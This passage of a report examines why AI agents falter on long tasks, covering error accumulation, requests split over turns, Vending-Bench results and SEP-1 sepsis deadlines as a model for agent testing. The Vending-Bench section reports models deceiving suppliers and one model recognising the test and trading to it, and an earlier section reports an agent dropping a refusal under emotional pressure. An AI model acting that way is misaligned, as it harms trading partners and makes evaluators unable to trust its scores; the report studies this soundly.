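Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because the model's own mistakes were accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its first-turn level even when all the inserted answers were right, so length alone caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they call self-conditioning.

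Larger models coped better with length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. A few correct examples can teach a model a new task because they make another correct answer likely, and a page of wrong sums makes another wrong sum likely in the same way. The agent in the company chat may also have been continuing a pattern when it kept reporting that it was waiting.

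Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the models tested. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason with reinforcement learning were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give correct answers instead of likely ones. Or the effect may have disappeared because the reasoning from earlier turns doesn't stay in the conversation, so the model works on each turn more or less afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, which fits the second explanation.

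Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do at once. In another test, Sinha and colleagues put all the words in one message and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every step carries the same independent risk of error, GPT-5's per-step accuracy was about 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 99.81%. Few exams could detect that gap, but it let GPT-5 handle a list 18 times as long, which is why Sinha and colleagues call diminishing returns an illusion.

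An agent with a programming tool would have the computer add the numbers, so 2,176 is not a limit on real work. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household chores and online shopping.

In ordinary runs, mistakes tend to follow other mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 agent mistakes. Errors in carrying out actions were the largest group, at 45% of the total. Only 35% of these were original faults, and the rest followed from something that had already gone wrong. Planning errors were 24% of the total, and 46% of those were original.

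Many of the mistakes that followed from earlier ones were probably not due to self-conditioning. If an agent leaves deleted records in an early table, every total calculated from that table will be wrong, even if the agent carries out the later steps perfectly. Clearing the conversation would stop the agent from imitating its errors, but it would not correct the table.

### A request that arrives in pieces

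Some runs go wrong because the agent settles on an answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by giving models the same request either in one message or spread over several. One request is a school mathematics problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. The researchers split it into five pieces. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next three mention his sister, the rate and the target, and the last on the list mentions the melting.

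A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so the model has to discard its first answer and rework the problem. Information on a hospital ward often arrives in a similar way. For example, staff may learn of a patient's penicillin allergy after someone has already chosen a drug.

Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the request per message, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. The scoring was lenient, because a conversation ended as a success as soon as the model under test gave a right answer, even if its earlier answers were wrong. Laban and colleagues used 600 requests of six kinds: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving maths problems, describing tables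 and summarising documents. They ran each request ten times with each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the request came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average. Models that got all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. The models weren't running out of context either, since most of the conversations fitted into 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of a current context window. In a smaller test with 31 requests and two models, splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to make the models do worse.

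Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into lower ability and greater inconsistency. For each request, they defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

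The measures don't cleanly separate ability from inconsistency. Four of the six kinds of task are marked only right or wrong. If a model gets such a request right in two to eight of its ten runs, its best case is 100 and its worst case is 0. A model that drops from ten successes to six therefore shows no loss of aptitude and the largest possible rise in unreliability. The figures show that models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but not that their chance of success had stayed the same.

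Laban and colleagues traced the failures to several behaviors. The models offered complete answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on those first attempts. They also gave the most weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between. Even with the models' randomness at its lowest setting, the best and worst runs still differed by about 30 points.

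Reasoning didn't help either, as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models, although reasoning had stopped self-conditioning in the dictionary task. The two results are compatible because each turn of the dictionary task supplies everything the model needs, so careful work is enough, whereas with the snowballs the model has to recognise that something is missing. The reasoning models' replies were also a third longer than the others', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

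### The same test on newer models

Laban has since repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The loss shrank most in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. Laban suspects that losses are larger in practice, because real users change their minds, unlike the simulated users in the experiment.

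Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same six kinds of task on five models, including two recent ones. Splitting the request lowered scores by 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete requests but not the smallest loss. Comparing losses between studies is risky because the set-up can change them substantially. GPT-4o's average loss works out at 28 points in Laban and colleagues' results, so the set-up made more difference than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither recent model was among the strongest available by the end of 2026.

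Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own replies had caused the damage. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. The success rate rose from 69% to 75%.

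Some of those reversals were due to chance. Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time, and when they repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice more, only 72% had the same kind of effect all three times. The gains did not come from shortening the conversation. On 264 conversations, replacing each reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the reply's original length gave an average gain of 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points from a single word.

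Blanking a model's replies raised scores by 22 points on calling software functions but lowered them by 13 on writing code, perhaps because an early draft of a program contains work worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did 15 points worse without its replies, while the other four models improved.

In 237 conversations where splitting the request had worsened the result, Li and colleagues blanked one reply at a time. Blanking a reply improved the result in 32% of positions, worsened it in 11% and changed nothing in the rest. The effect barely depended on how recent the reply was. A harness that only deletes the oldest messages would therefore remove both helpful and harmful ones.

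*ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools while talking to a user, included a newer and stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up, and scores then stayed roughly flat. The comparison may exaggerate the drop because the LLM judge couldn't see what the agent's tools had returned earlier in the conversation, so it could mistake a correctly reused fact for an invented one.

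Developers may be able to fix much of this problem through training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait for the whole request, then answer as it would have if given everything at once. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on requests given in parts.

### Rules that lose their force and goals that shift

An agent can understand its instructions at the start of a task and still break them hours later. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a long-running email agent that was told never to answer requests from outside its organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it answered a polite message from outside, although the instruction was still in its context window. In Laban and colleagues' short conversations, the first message carried extra weight, but here the agent broke a rule it had been given first.

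An agent can also abandon a goal under pressure. In another incident, an agent refused a request several times, then complied after repeated emotional appeals. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute this to the growing record of the exchange, which gradually weakened its refusals. This failure differs from the email agent's because the attacker kept bringing the subject up, so the agent can hardly have overlooked it.

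Neither incident came from a controlled experiment. The email agent might have answered the same message on its first turn, which would mean its goal hadn't drifted. To find out, a tester could send an identical outside request after 1, 100 and 500 turns of ordinary mail, with several runs at each length. A second version could replace the ordinary mail with pressure to break the rule. If the agent complied with the request more often after more turns of ordinary mail, it would be paying less attention to the rule. If this happened only in the second version, the agent would be giving in to pressure.

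The safest way to keep an agent from breaking a fixed rule is to enforce the rule in software rather than rely on the model to follow it. A harness can block mail to addresses outside the organisation, and a database can deny the agent access to the payments tables. This works only for rules that software can check, and software can't easily check whether a message reveals too much.

### Reminders, summaries and fresh starts

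Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. In one, every new message also repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation ran as before, but a final message listed all the pieces and gave the model another try. These are the average scores:

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
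| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repeating the pieces recovered just under a fifth of GPT-4o's loss and a third of GPT-4o mini's. The final list recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, but in practice nobody knows which message will be the last.

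GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the list came at the end of a conversation than when it got the same list on its own, though it had every fact both times. GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. A reminder restores missing or neglected facts, but the model's old guesses stay in the conversation, and only a fresh context removes them. The Decoder reports that the researchers advise having the model summarise all the requests so far and starting a new conversation from the summary.

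The lists in the experiment contained every piece, but a model's summary might leave some out. This risk looks small for software work, where the models that Belcak and colleagues tested did about as well with summaries as with their full histories. But most of the evidence about a bug is in the files, where an agent can look again. A detail that a user mentions only once can be lost unless the agent also has notes or a searchable record.

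It is hard to tell from the tests described here how much notes help. Errors in them also persist. If an agent wrongly notes that a colleague has already replied, it will read the same statement every time it checks, and a fresh context will give the model no reason to doubt it.

An agent's checks on itself are a weak remedy for false notes and bad early work. Sinha and colleagues found that telling a model to verify its own answers didn't fully remove self-conditioning in the dictionary task, and that taking a majority vote over several answers increased the number of steps only slightly. A separate checking agent wouldn't have the first agent's mistakes in its context window, but to benefit from this it would have to read the files or the chat directly rather than rely on the first agent's account of them.

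Using several agents doesn't guarantee that one will notice a problem, as the failed teams in Wang, Wen and colleagues' study showed. A fair test would run the same tasks with and without a checking agent, at the same total cost, and count both the mistakes the checking agent caught and the correct steps it broke.

### A simulated year of running a vending machine

All these failures can occur in a single run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent's score is the money in its account at the end of the year. The run ends early if it fails to pay the daily fee for more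 than ten days in a row.

A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, far more than any context window mentioned so far can hold. The agent can take notes and set reminders. Andon Labs improved these tools for the second version of the benchmark, but it also made suppliers less honest, let deliveries arrive late and simplified the scoring, so comparing the two versions can't show how much the notes helped.

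In the original version of Vending-Bench, agents often failed because they lost track of the state of their business. systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*, a summary of the first paper, says that every model's results varied widely and that runs could enter "catastrophic cycles" after a model misread its situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human baseline on average, but some of its runs also went badly.

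The weaker results that Andon Labs describes for the second version look more like poor judgement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and energy drinks for $6, which left little room for profit.

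The best recent agents largely avoid the collapse partway through the year that marked the early runs. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of getting worse, and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ended the year with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

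But the bank balance depends on more than staying on track. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than the older Claude Opus 5, which averaged $11,182, and bargaining skill could explain a gap of that size. The balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money. Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' terms, the score reflects the outcome *G* but not the conditions *I* that should hold along the way.

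Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, came only 12th. The Chinese report 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model identified the task as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a likely set-up and customer complaints as exam questions. This was partly correct, since under the published rules suppliers may cheat or close and customers may demand refunds. But the model traded too cautiously all year, bargaining weakly and placing orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

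## Sepsis care as a task that lasts for hours

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treating it may have only a few hours to make up for a mistake, and some mistakes can't be undone, whereas an agent that runs a simulated vending machine has most of a year to recover from a bad week. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international guideline for adults, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths worldwide each year. In the United States, at least 1.7 million adults develop sepsis each year and about 350,000 die, according to government estimates in HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026).

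In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation fails too. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and organs run short of oxygen. An international consensus in 2016 defined septic shock as sepsis in which the patient, even after receiving enough fluid, needs drugs to keep blood pressure up and has a lactate level above 2 millimoles per litre.

Doctors give antibiotics to fight the infection and salt solution through a vein to restore blood volume. If blood pressure stays low, they add a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. No single test can confirm or exclude sepsis, so doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure what is wrong.

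### The American measure and the international guideline

Since October 2015, American hospitals have had to report how often they complete a sepsis bundle called SEP-1. The results now affect how much they are paid by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Version 5.18a is current, according to Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026), and version 5.19 replaces it in January 2027.

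*Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) summarises the SEP-1 rules. The clock starts when the last of three findings appears, provided all three occur within six hours: a clinician's note that the patient may have an infection, at least two general signs of inflammation (such as a fast pulse and fast breathing), and a failing organ. SEP-1 calls this combination severe sepsis. Staff then have three hours to measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. If the first lactate was above 2, they must repeat it within six hours. A patient with low blood pressure or a lactate of 4 or more also needs 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours.

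A separate clock for septic shock starts if blood pressure stays low after the fluid, the first lactate was 4 or more, or a clinician records possible shock. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0500* then gives staff six hours to re-examine the patient's circulation and, if blood pressure is still low, start a vasopressor.

The Surviving Sepsis guideline is meant to advise doctors, not to score them. A panel of 69 people from 23 countries agreed on the 129 statements in the 2026 edition, which replaced the one from 2021 (Society of Critical Care Medicine, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, 2026).

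| | SEP-1 | 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | When the last of the three findings appears | When a clinician recognises or first suspects sepsis |
| Antibiotics | Within 3 hours | Ideally within 1 hour for shock or probable sepsis; within 3 hours for possible sepsis without shock, if concern persists; wait and watch if infection is unlikely |
| Fluid | 30 ml/kg within 3 hours for low blood pressure or lactate of 4 or more | At least 30 ml/kg in the first 3 hours for shock or poor blood supply to the organs, adapted to the patient |
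| Repeat lactate | Within 6 hours if the first was above 2 | Repeated measurements to guide treatment, with no fixed deadline |
| Vasopressor | Within 6 hours of shock if blood pressure stays low | After the first fluid if blood pressure stays low, or alongside it in unstable shock |

A 2018 bundle called for all the first steps within one hour. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (2026) explains that the new edition of the guideline times each step separately. The guideline sets an antibiotic deadline two hours earlier than SEP-1's for patients in shock, but gives doctors more freedom to wait when a patient may not have an infection.

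### One patient from one o'clock to seven

An invented patient shows how these deadlines interact. A 68-year-old man who weighs 80 kilograms and has mild heart failure arrives at an emergency department at 1:00 p.m., breathless and confused.

| Time | Known | Due | Pending | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Pulse 112, 26 breaths a minute, blood pressure 104/60, no fever | Examination, lactate, other blood tests, chest X-ray | Every result | Signs of infection, or of another cause such as a heart attack |
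| 1:50 | Doctor noted "possible pneumonia" at 1:20; lactate is 3.1 | Cultures and antibiotics by 4:50, second lactate by 7:50 | X-ray | A clear X-ray, which would make pneumonia less likely |
| 2:30 | X-ray at 2:10 shows a shadow on one lung; nurse took cultures at 2:15 and now gives an antibiotic | Blood pressure checks; second lactate, planned for 4:00 | Cultures, for a day or more | Falling blood pressure, or a reaction to the drug |
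| 3:10 | Two low readings, the latest 82/46 | Fluid by 6:10 | Response to the fluid | Worse breathing, a sign of too much fluid |
| 4:55 | Blood pressure reached 96/52 at 3:50 but is 80/42 after the fluid | Vasopressor, new examination, the second lactate that nobody took at 4:00 | Response to the drug | A rising lactate |
| 5:40 | Blood pressure is 98/50 on the vasopressor; second lactate is 4.6 | A search for another cause | Scan of the chest | A cause other than infection |
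| 7:00 | Scan shows a large blood clot in the lungs | Treatment for the clot, no more routine fluid, a decision on the antibiotic | Cultures | Bacteria in the cultures |

SEP-1's clock starts at 1:50, when the lactate result supplies the last of the three findings. The guideline's three-hour limit for the antibiotic starts at 1:20, when the doctor first suspects an infection. The X-ray then makes pneumonia probable rather than just possible, which moves the guideline's deadline from 4:20 to about 3:10. The doctor has to notice that the X-ray has changed the deadline as well as the likely diagnosis.

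The nurse takes the cultures first because an antibiotic can stop bacteria from growing in the sample. If she gave the antibiotic first, she couldn't fix the mistake by taking a sample later. The laboratory needs a day or more to grow the bacteria, so the doctor chooses a drug without knowing which bacterium it has to kill, and someone on another shift may have to change the drug.

The standard amount of fluid for an 80-kilogram man is 2,400 millilitres, which could cause fluid to build up in the lungs of someone with heart failure. The doctor orders 1,500 millilitres instead and records the reason. Under the rules for 2025 discharges in Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), the smaller amount counts as the target if one note or order gives both the volume and a reason. If the doctor gave the same amount without recording a reason, the case would fail.

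Halfway through the fluid, blood pressure rises to 96/52. A reasonable plan might be to finish the fluid and watch. An hour later the pressure is 80/42, a mean of about 55, which is below the target of 60 to 65 that the guideline suggests for patients aged 65 or over. The guideline's first-choice vasopressor is norepinephrine, which staff can start through an ordinary drip in the arm while they prepare a line into a larger vein. Under SEP-1, they would have until 10:55 that evening to start a vasopressor, but they should not wait that long.

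The second lactate sample is due at 4:00, but the nurse doesn't take it then because the man is being moved to another room. No alarm sounds, and the chart has a missing value rather than a wrong one. A nurse takes the sample at 5:10, well before SEP-1's deadline of 7:50. The result shows that the man is getting worse despite treatment, information the doctor could have used an hour earlier.

The clot explains the breathlessness, the fast pulse and the low blood pressure. The shadow on the X-ray may be lung tissue that has lost its blood supply. Fluid was due at 3:10, but at 7:00 more of it could harm the man by overloading the right side of his heart. SCCM advises doctors to keep looking for other diagnoses and to stop antibiotics if they find or strongly suspect one. If the scan had shown only pneumonia, he would have stayed on the sepsis plan and gone to intensive care, ideally within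 six hours.

Such reversals aren't rare. Rhee and colleagues had clinicians review the records of 590 patients whom hospitals had assessed under SEP-1. The reviewers concluded in hindsight that 155 of them (26%) had been ill on arrival mainly because of something other than a bacterial infection.

### Seven exam questions and about 70 minutes of work

Each row of the table would make a fair exam question. For example, a patient with suspected pneumonia has a blood pressure of 80/42 after 1,500 millilitres of fluid, and the model must choose the next treatment. A model could answer all seven questions correctly, and so have perfect single-answer accuracy, without showing that it would notice the missing lactate at 4:00 on its own, because a question about the lactate would already draw its attention to it.

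The questions would also fix the facts in advance, whereas a doctor who gave less fluid would find the patient in a different condition at 4:55. By then the staff are working to deadlines counted from 1:50, 3:10 and 4:55, and they have other patients. An agent that replaced them would have to act on time without a prompt for each action, then abandon the original diagnosis when the scan contradicts it.

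The six hours are elapsed time, not human task time. The doctor might spend 15 minutes on the first examination, 20 on tests and orders, 20 on later visits to the bedside, and 15 on the scan and the new treatment. That makes 70 minutes, so on METR's scale this is a task of a little over an hour. (Counting the nurses' work would add to the total, but an evaluator would have to say whose work the agent was replacing.)

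Confusing the two would change a forecast considerably. An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours and METR's average slope would have a 94% chance of completing a 70-minute software task and a 79% chance of completing a six-hour one. Neither figure predicts how the agent would do with this patient, whose second lactate went missing during a wait.

The case does meet METR's requirement that a task be a coherent unit of work. A hospital couldn't give the seven decisions to seven doctors who never spoke to one another. The doctor at 4:55 would need to know how much fluid the man had received and why he got less than usual, and the doctor at 7:00 would need to know that the pneumonia diagnosis was provisional.

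### All-or-none scoring

A hospital gets credit for a SEP-1 patient only if staff complete every required item on time. Giving the antibiotic after three hours and five minutes counts the same as never giving it. If a bundle has eight independent items and staff complete each one 97% of the time, the *p^n* formula gives

$$0.97^8 = 0.78$$

so 22% of patients miss at least one item, although a report on any single item would look excellent. To complete the whole bundle for 95% of patients, staff would need to get each item right 99.4% of the time.

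Real failures may not be independent. Full compliance would be 97% if the same few patients missed every item, perhaps because staff recognised their sepsis too late, and 76% if no patient missed more than one. The figure for independent items is close to this lower limit, so if a hospital scores much higher, its failures are probably concentrated in a minority of patients.

The number of items also depends on how ill the patient is. Under SEP-1, a patient without shock whose first lactate is 3 needs four items: the first lactate, cultures, antibiotics and a second lactate. A patient who remains in shock after receiving fluid needs seven: those four plus the fluid, a vasopressor and a repeat examination. If staff completed each item 97% of the time, they would complete the bundle for 89% of the first group and 81% of the second. The sicker patients would have more failures even if staff were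 equally careful with everyone.

In actual patient records, one item, fluid, pulled down the overall pass rate. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) reports results for patients at the University of California San Diego in early 2022. Among the cases reviewers checked for each item, staff took timely cultures in 98%, took the first and second lactate in 92% each, and gave antibiotics in 90%. But they met the fluid requirement for only 5 of the 17 patients who needed fluid, and 16 of 38 patients (42%) passed overall. The rates for each item cover different patients, partly because the rules let reviewers stop at the first failure.

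### How often hospitals complete the bundle

*Hospital Compare spotlights hospitals’ sepsis performance*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports a national average of 49% for the first nine months of 2017. In Rhee and colleagues' sample from four teaching hospitals between 2019 and 2022, 56.8% of patients received fully compliant care. The most common failure was too little fluid (31% of failed cases), followed by a missing second lactate measurement (20%) and late antibiotics (16%).

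More recent figures come from Medicare's payment standards. MHA's *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026) lists an achievement threshold of 59.7% and a benchmark of 84.4%. The threshold is the median hospital's score in an earlier baseline period, and the benchmark is the average score of the top tenth. If the bundle had eight independent items, those scores would correspond to about 94% and 98% per item, a difference of about four points.

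A few hospitals do better still. *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores* (Bean, 2026) lists those that scored 95 or above in the year to June 2025. Some had only 19 cases, so a single failure lowers the score by more than five points, but Colquitt Regional Medical Center in Georgia scored 95 with 366 cases.

These figures are a reasonable baseline for an agent if its patients are similar. A score of 70% would look poor on a medical exam but would be well above the median hospital's score on SEP-1.

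### Does delay cost lives?

The best-known evidence comes from New York State, which required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) covers 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals. Each extra hour taken to complete the lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital, as was each extra hour taken to give the antibiotics alone. The time taken to finish the fluid had no clear association with deaths in hospital.

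For patients with a 20% risk of death, 4% higher odds per hour of delay would raise the risk to about 22% after three hours and 24% after six. That is two to four more deaths per 100 patients. If the delay causes them, starting treatment earlier is a simple change with a large effect.

The study can't establish that delaying treatment increases the risk of death, because nobody assigned the delays at random. Doctors may take longer to recognise sepsis in a confused patient without a fever, who may also be more likely to die for other reasons. That would exaggerate the harm from delay. Doctors may also treat the most obviously ill patients first, which would hide some of the harm. Seymour and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but only those the hospitals had recorded.

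To examine how much those differences matter, Rhee and colleagues had clinicians read the notes and extract details that databases usually lack. Of the patients who received compliant care, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the others. Before adjustment, the odds ratio for death was 0.60, where 1 means no difference. It rose to 0.71 after they accounted for age and other illnesses, and to 0.86 after they added the severity of the sepsis. When they also included complications such as confusion, bedside procedures and other acute conditions, it was 1.08.

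The apparent benefit disappeared, but the study included only 81 deaths, and the final estimate's 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 1.91. That range is compatible with both substantial benefit and substantial harm from the bundle. The study also tests compliance with a set of rules, not the effect of each hour's delay, so it doesn't directly contradict the New York result.

Comparing hospitals before and after SEP-1 avoids some of these problems. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (2021) covers 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Lactate testing increased as soon as the measure began. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics was already rising and kept rising at the same pace, and the combined rate of death and discharge to hospice did not improve. A systematic review led by Ford (2025), *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic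 Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, found 17 studies, all observational and none with a low risk of bias. It found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking the measure to lower mortality, and recommended that Medicare reconsider tying payment to it.

Rigid deadlines can also lead to overtreatment. A doctor with 20 minutes left may give antibiotics to someone with a clot or heart failure, because a late dose counts as a failure and an unnecessary one does not. Hallie Prescott, who co-chaired the 2026 guideline, said in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship* that broad antibiotics deplete healthy gut bacteria, which is linked to worse outcomes. Her panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all its main antibiotic deadlines as very low, but still recommended the one-hour target for shock and probable sepsis.

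Together, the studies weaken the case for giving every patient the same deadline more than they weaken the case for treating septic shock quickly. None of them shows that a patient in shock can safely wait, and a trial that deliberately delayed antibiotics for these patients would be hard to justify. An agent's compliance score would therefore measure whether it completed the required steps on time, but would be weak evidence of how many of its patients would survive.

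### Reading the finished chart

Hospitals find out whether they met SEP-1 through a 63-step chart review, often done months after patients have left. SEP-1 is the only measure in the inpatient manual that still depends on this kind of review, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025).

Boussina and colleagues automated the review in San Diego by turning the 63 steps into an ordinary computer program. When a step needs a laboratory value or a blood pressure, the program reads it from the hospital's database. When a step needs something from the doctors' notes, the program retrieves the six most relevant passages and asks a language model a question about them. The model, SOLAR 10.7B, was small even in 2024 and had a context window of about 8,000 tokens.

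On 100 charts, the system agreed with the human reviewers 90 times on whether the case passed, failed or fell outside the measure. Since 62 of the charts fell outside it, a system that always answered "outside the measure" would have agreed 62 times. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82. A physician reviewed the ten disagreements and judged the system right in four. Five of the ten were about whether severe sepsis was present or when it began. The system ran three times and categorized each chart the same way every time.

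This job has more steps than treating the man with the clot, but the program keeps track of them, so the model can't lose its place. The model answers one short question at a time about a record that no longer changes. The questions also specify what to look for, such as whether staff repeated the lactate. If the model answers wrongly, someone can ask again, and the patient isn't harmed in the meantime. The job therefore tests something close to single-answer accuracy, repeated many times inside a good harness.

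In a later trial at the same university, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used automated review to give doctors faster feedback. They randomly divided 66 emergency physicians into two groups. The system reviewed every sepsis case at discharge, and physicians in one group received an email explaining whether they had passed and, if not, why. The others received the usual feedback, which covers only a sample of cases and arrives three to four months later. (HospiMedica reports that the system often works while care is still going on, but in the trial it ran at discharge.)

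Compliance was 82.9% in the group with rapid feedback and 70.1% in the control group. The system agreed with experts on 92% of cases. Most of the improvement came from the fluid item, which 1.7% of patients in the feedback group failed, compared with 13.2% in the control group. But among patients with recorded fluid volumes, 74.0% of the feedback group and 66.7% of the control group actually received the full 30 millilitres per kilogram, a difference that could be due to chance.

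Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may simply have become better at writing down why they gave less, as the doctor did for the man with heart failure. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The trial shows that a language model can help a hospital raise its score, which is useful, but it didn't test whether a model could treat the patients.

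### Using the bundle to test an agent

SEP-1 was an attempt to standardise sepsis care, and Sepsis Alliance, an advocacy group, supports it as the only nationally standardised measure of whether patients receive timely, evidence-based treatment. Its use as a test of AI agents is an inference from its structure. The bundle lists the required actions, sets deadlines for most of them that testers can check against timestamps, adds new actions as the patient's condition changes, and gives no credit for partial completion. These are the main features of a test of sustained performance, and few other medical tasks have them so explicitly.

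The same explicitness makes part of the test easy to automate. A short program could set an alarm for the second lactate as soon as the first result came back above 2. An agent with that alarm in its harness might complete the item every time, and a hospital should want it to have one. But its score would be weak evidence of whether the model itself can keep track of a patient for six hours. A tester could run the agent with and without the alarm to separate the model's ability from the alarm's effect.

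An alarm can't help staff decide whether the clock should have started, or whether 2,400 millilitres is too much for this man's heart. Testing those decisions requires patients who look septic but turn out not to be. SEP-1's cases are a poor source of such patients, because the measure includes only patients with a diagnosis code for sepsis. If the man with the clot left hospital without that code, no SEP-1 reviewer would open his chart, even though staff had spent most of the afternoon working to SEP-1's deadlines.

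## Simulated patients and emergency shifts

Simulated patients can have any disease, including one that only looks like sepsis, and they can get worse while the agent is thinking. Two studies from 2026 put agents in charge of such patients. In one, an agent that treated one patient at a time usually finished within minutes and did better than medical students. In the other, agents that ran an emergency department shift mostly made the right diagnoses but left much of the treatment undone.

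### One patient at a time

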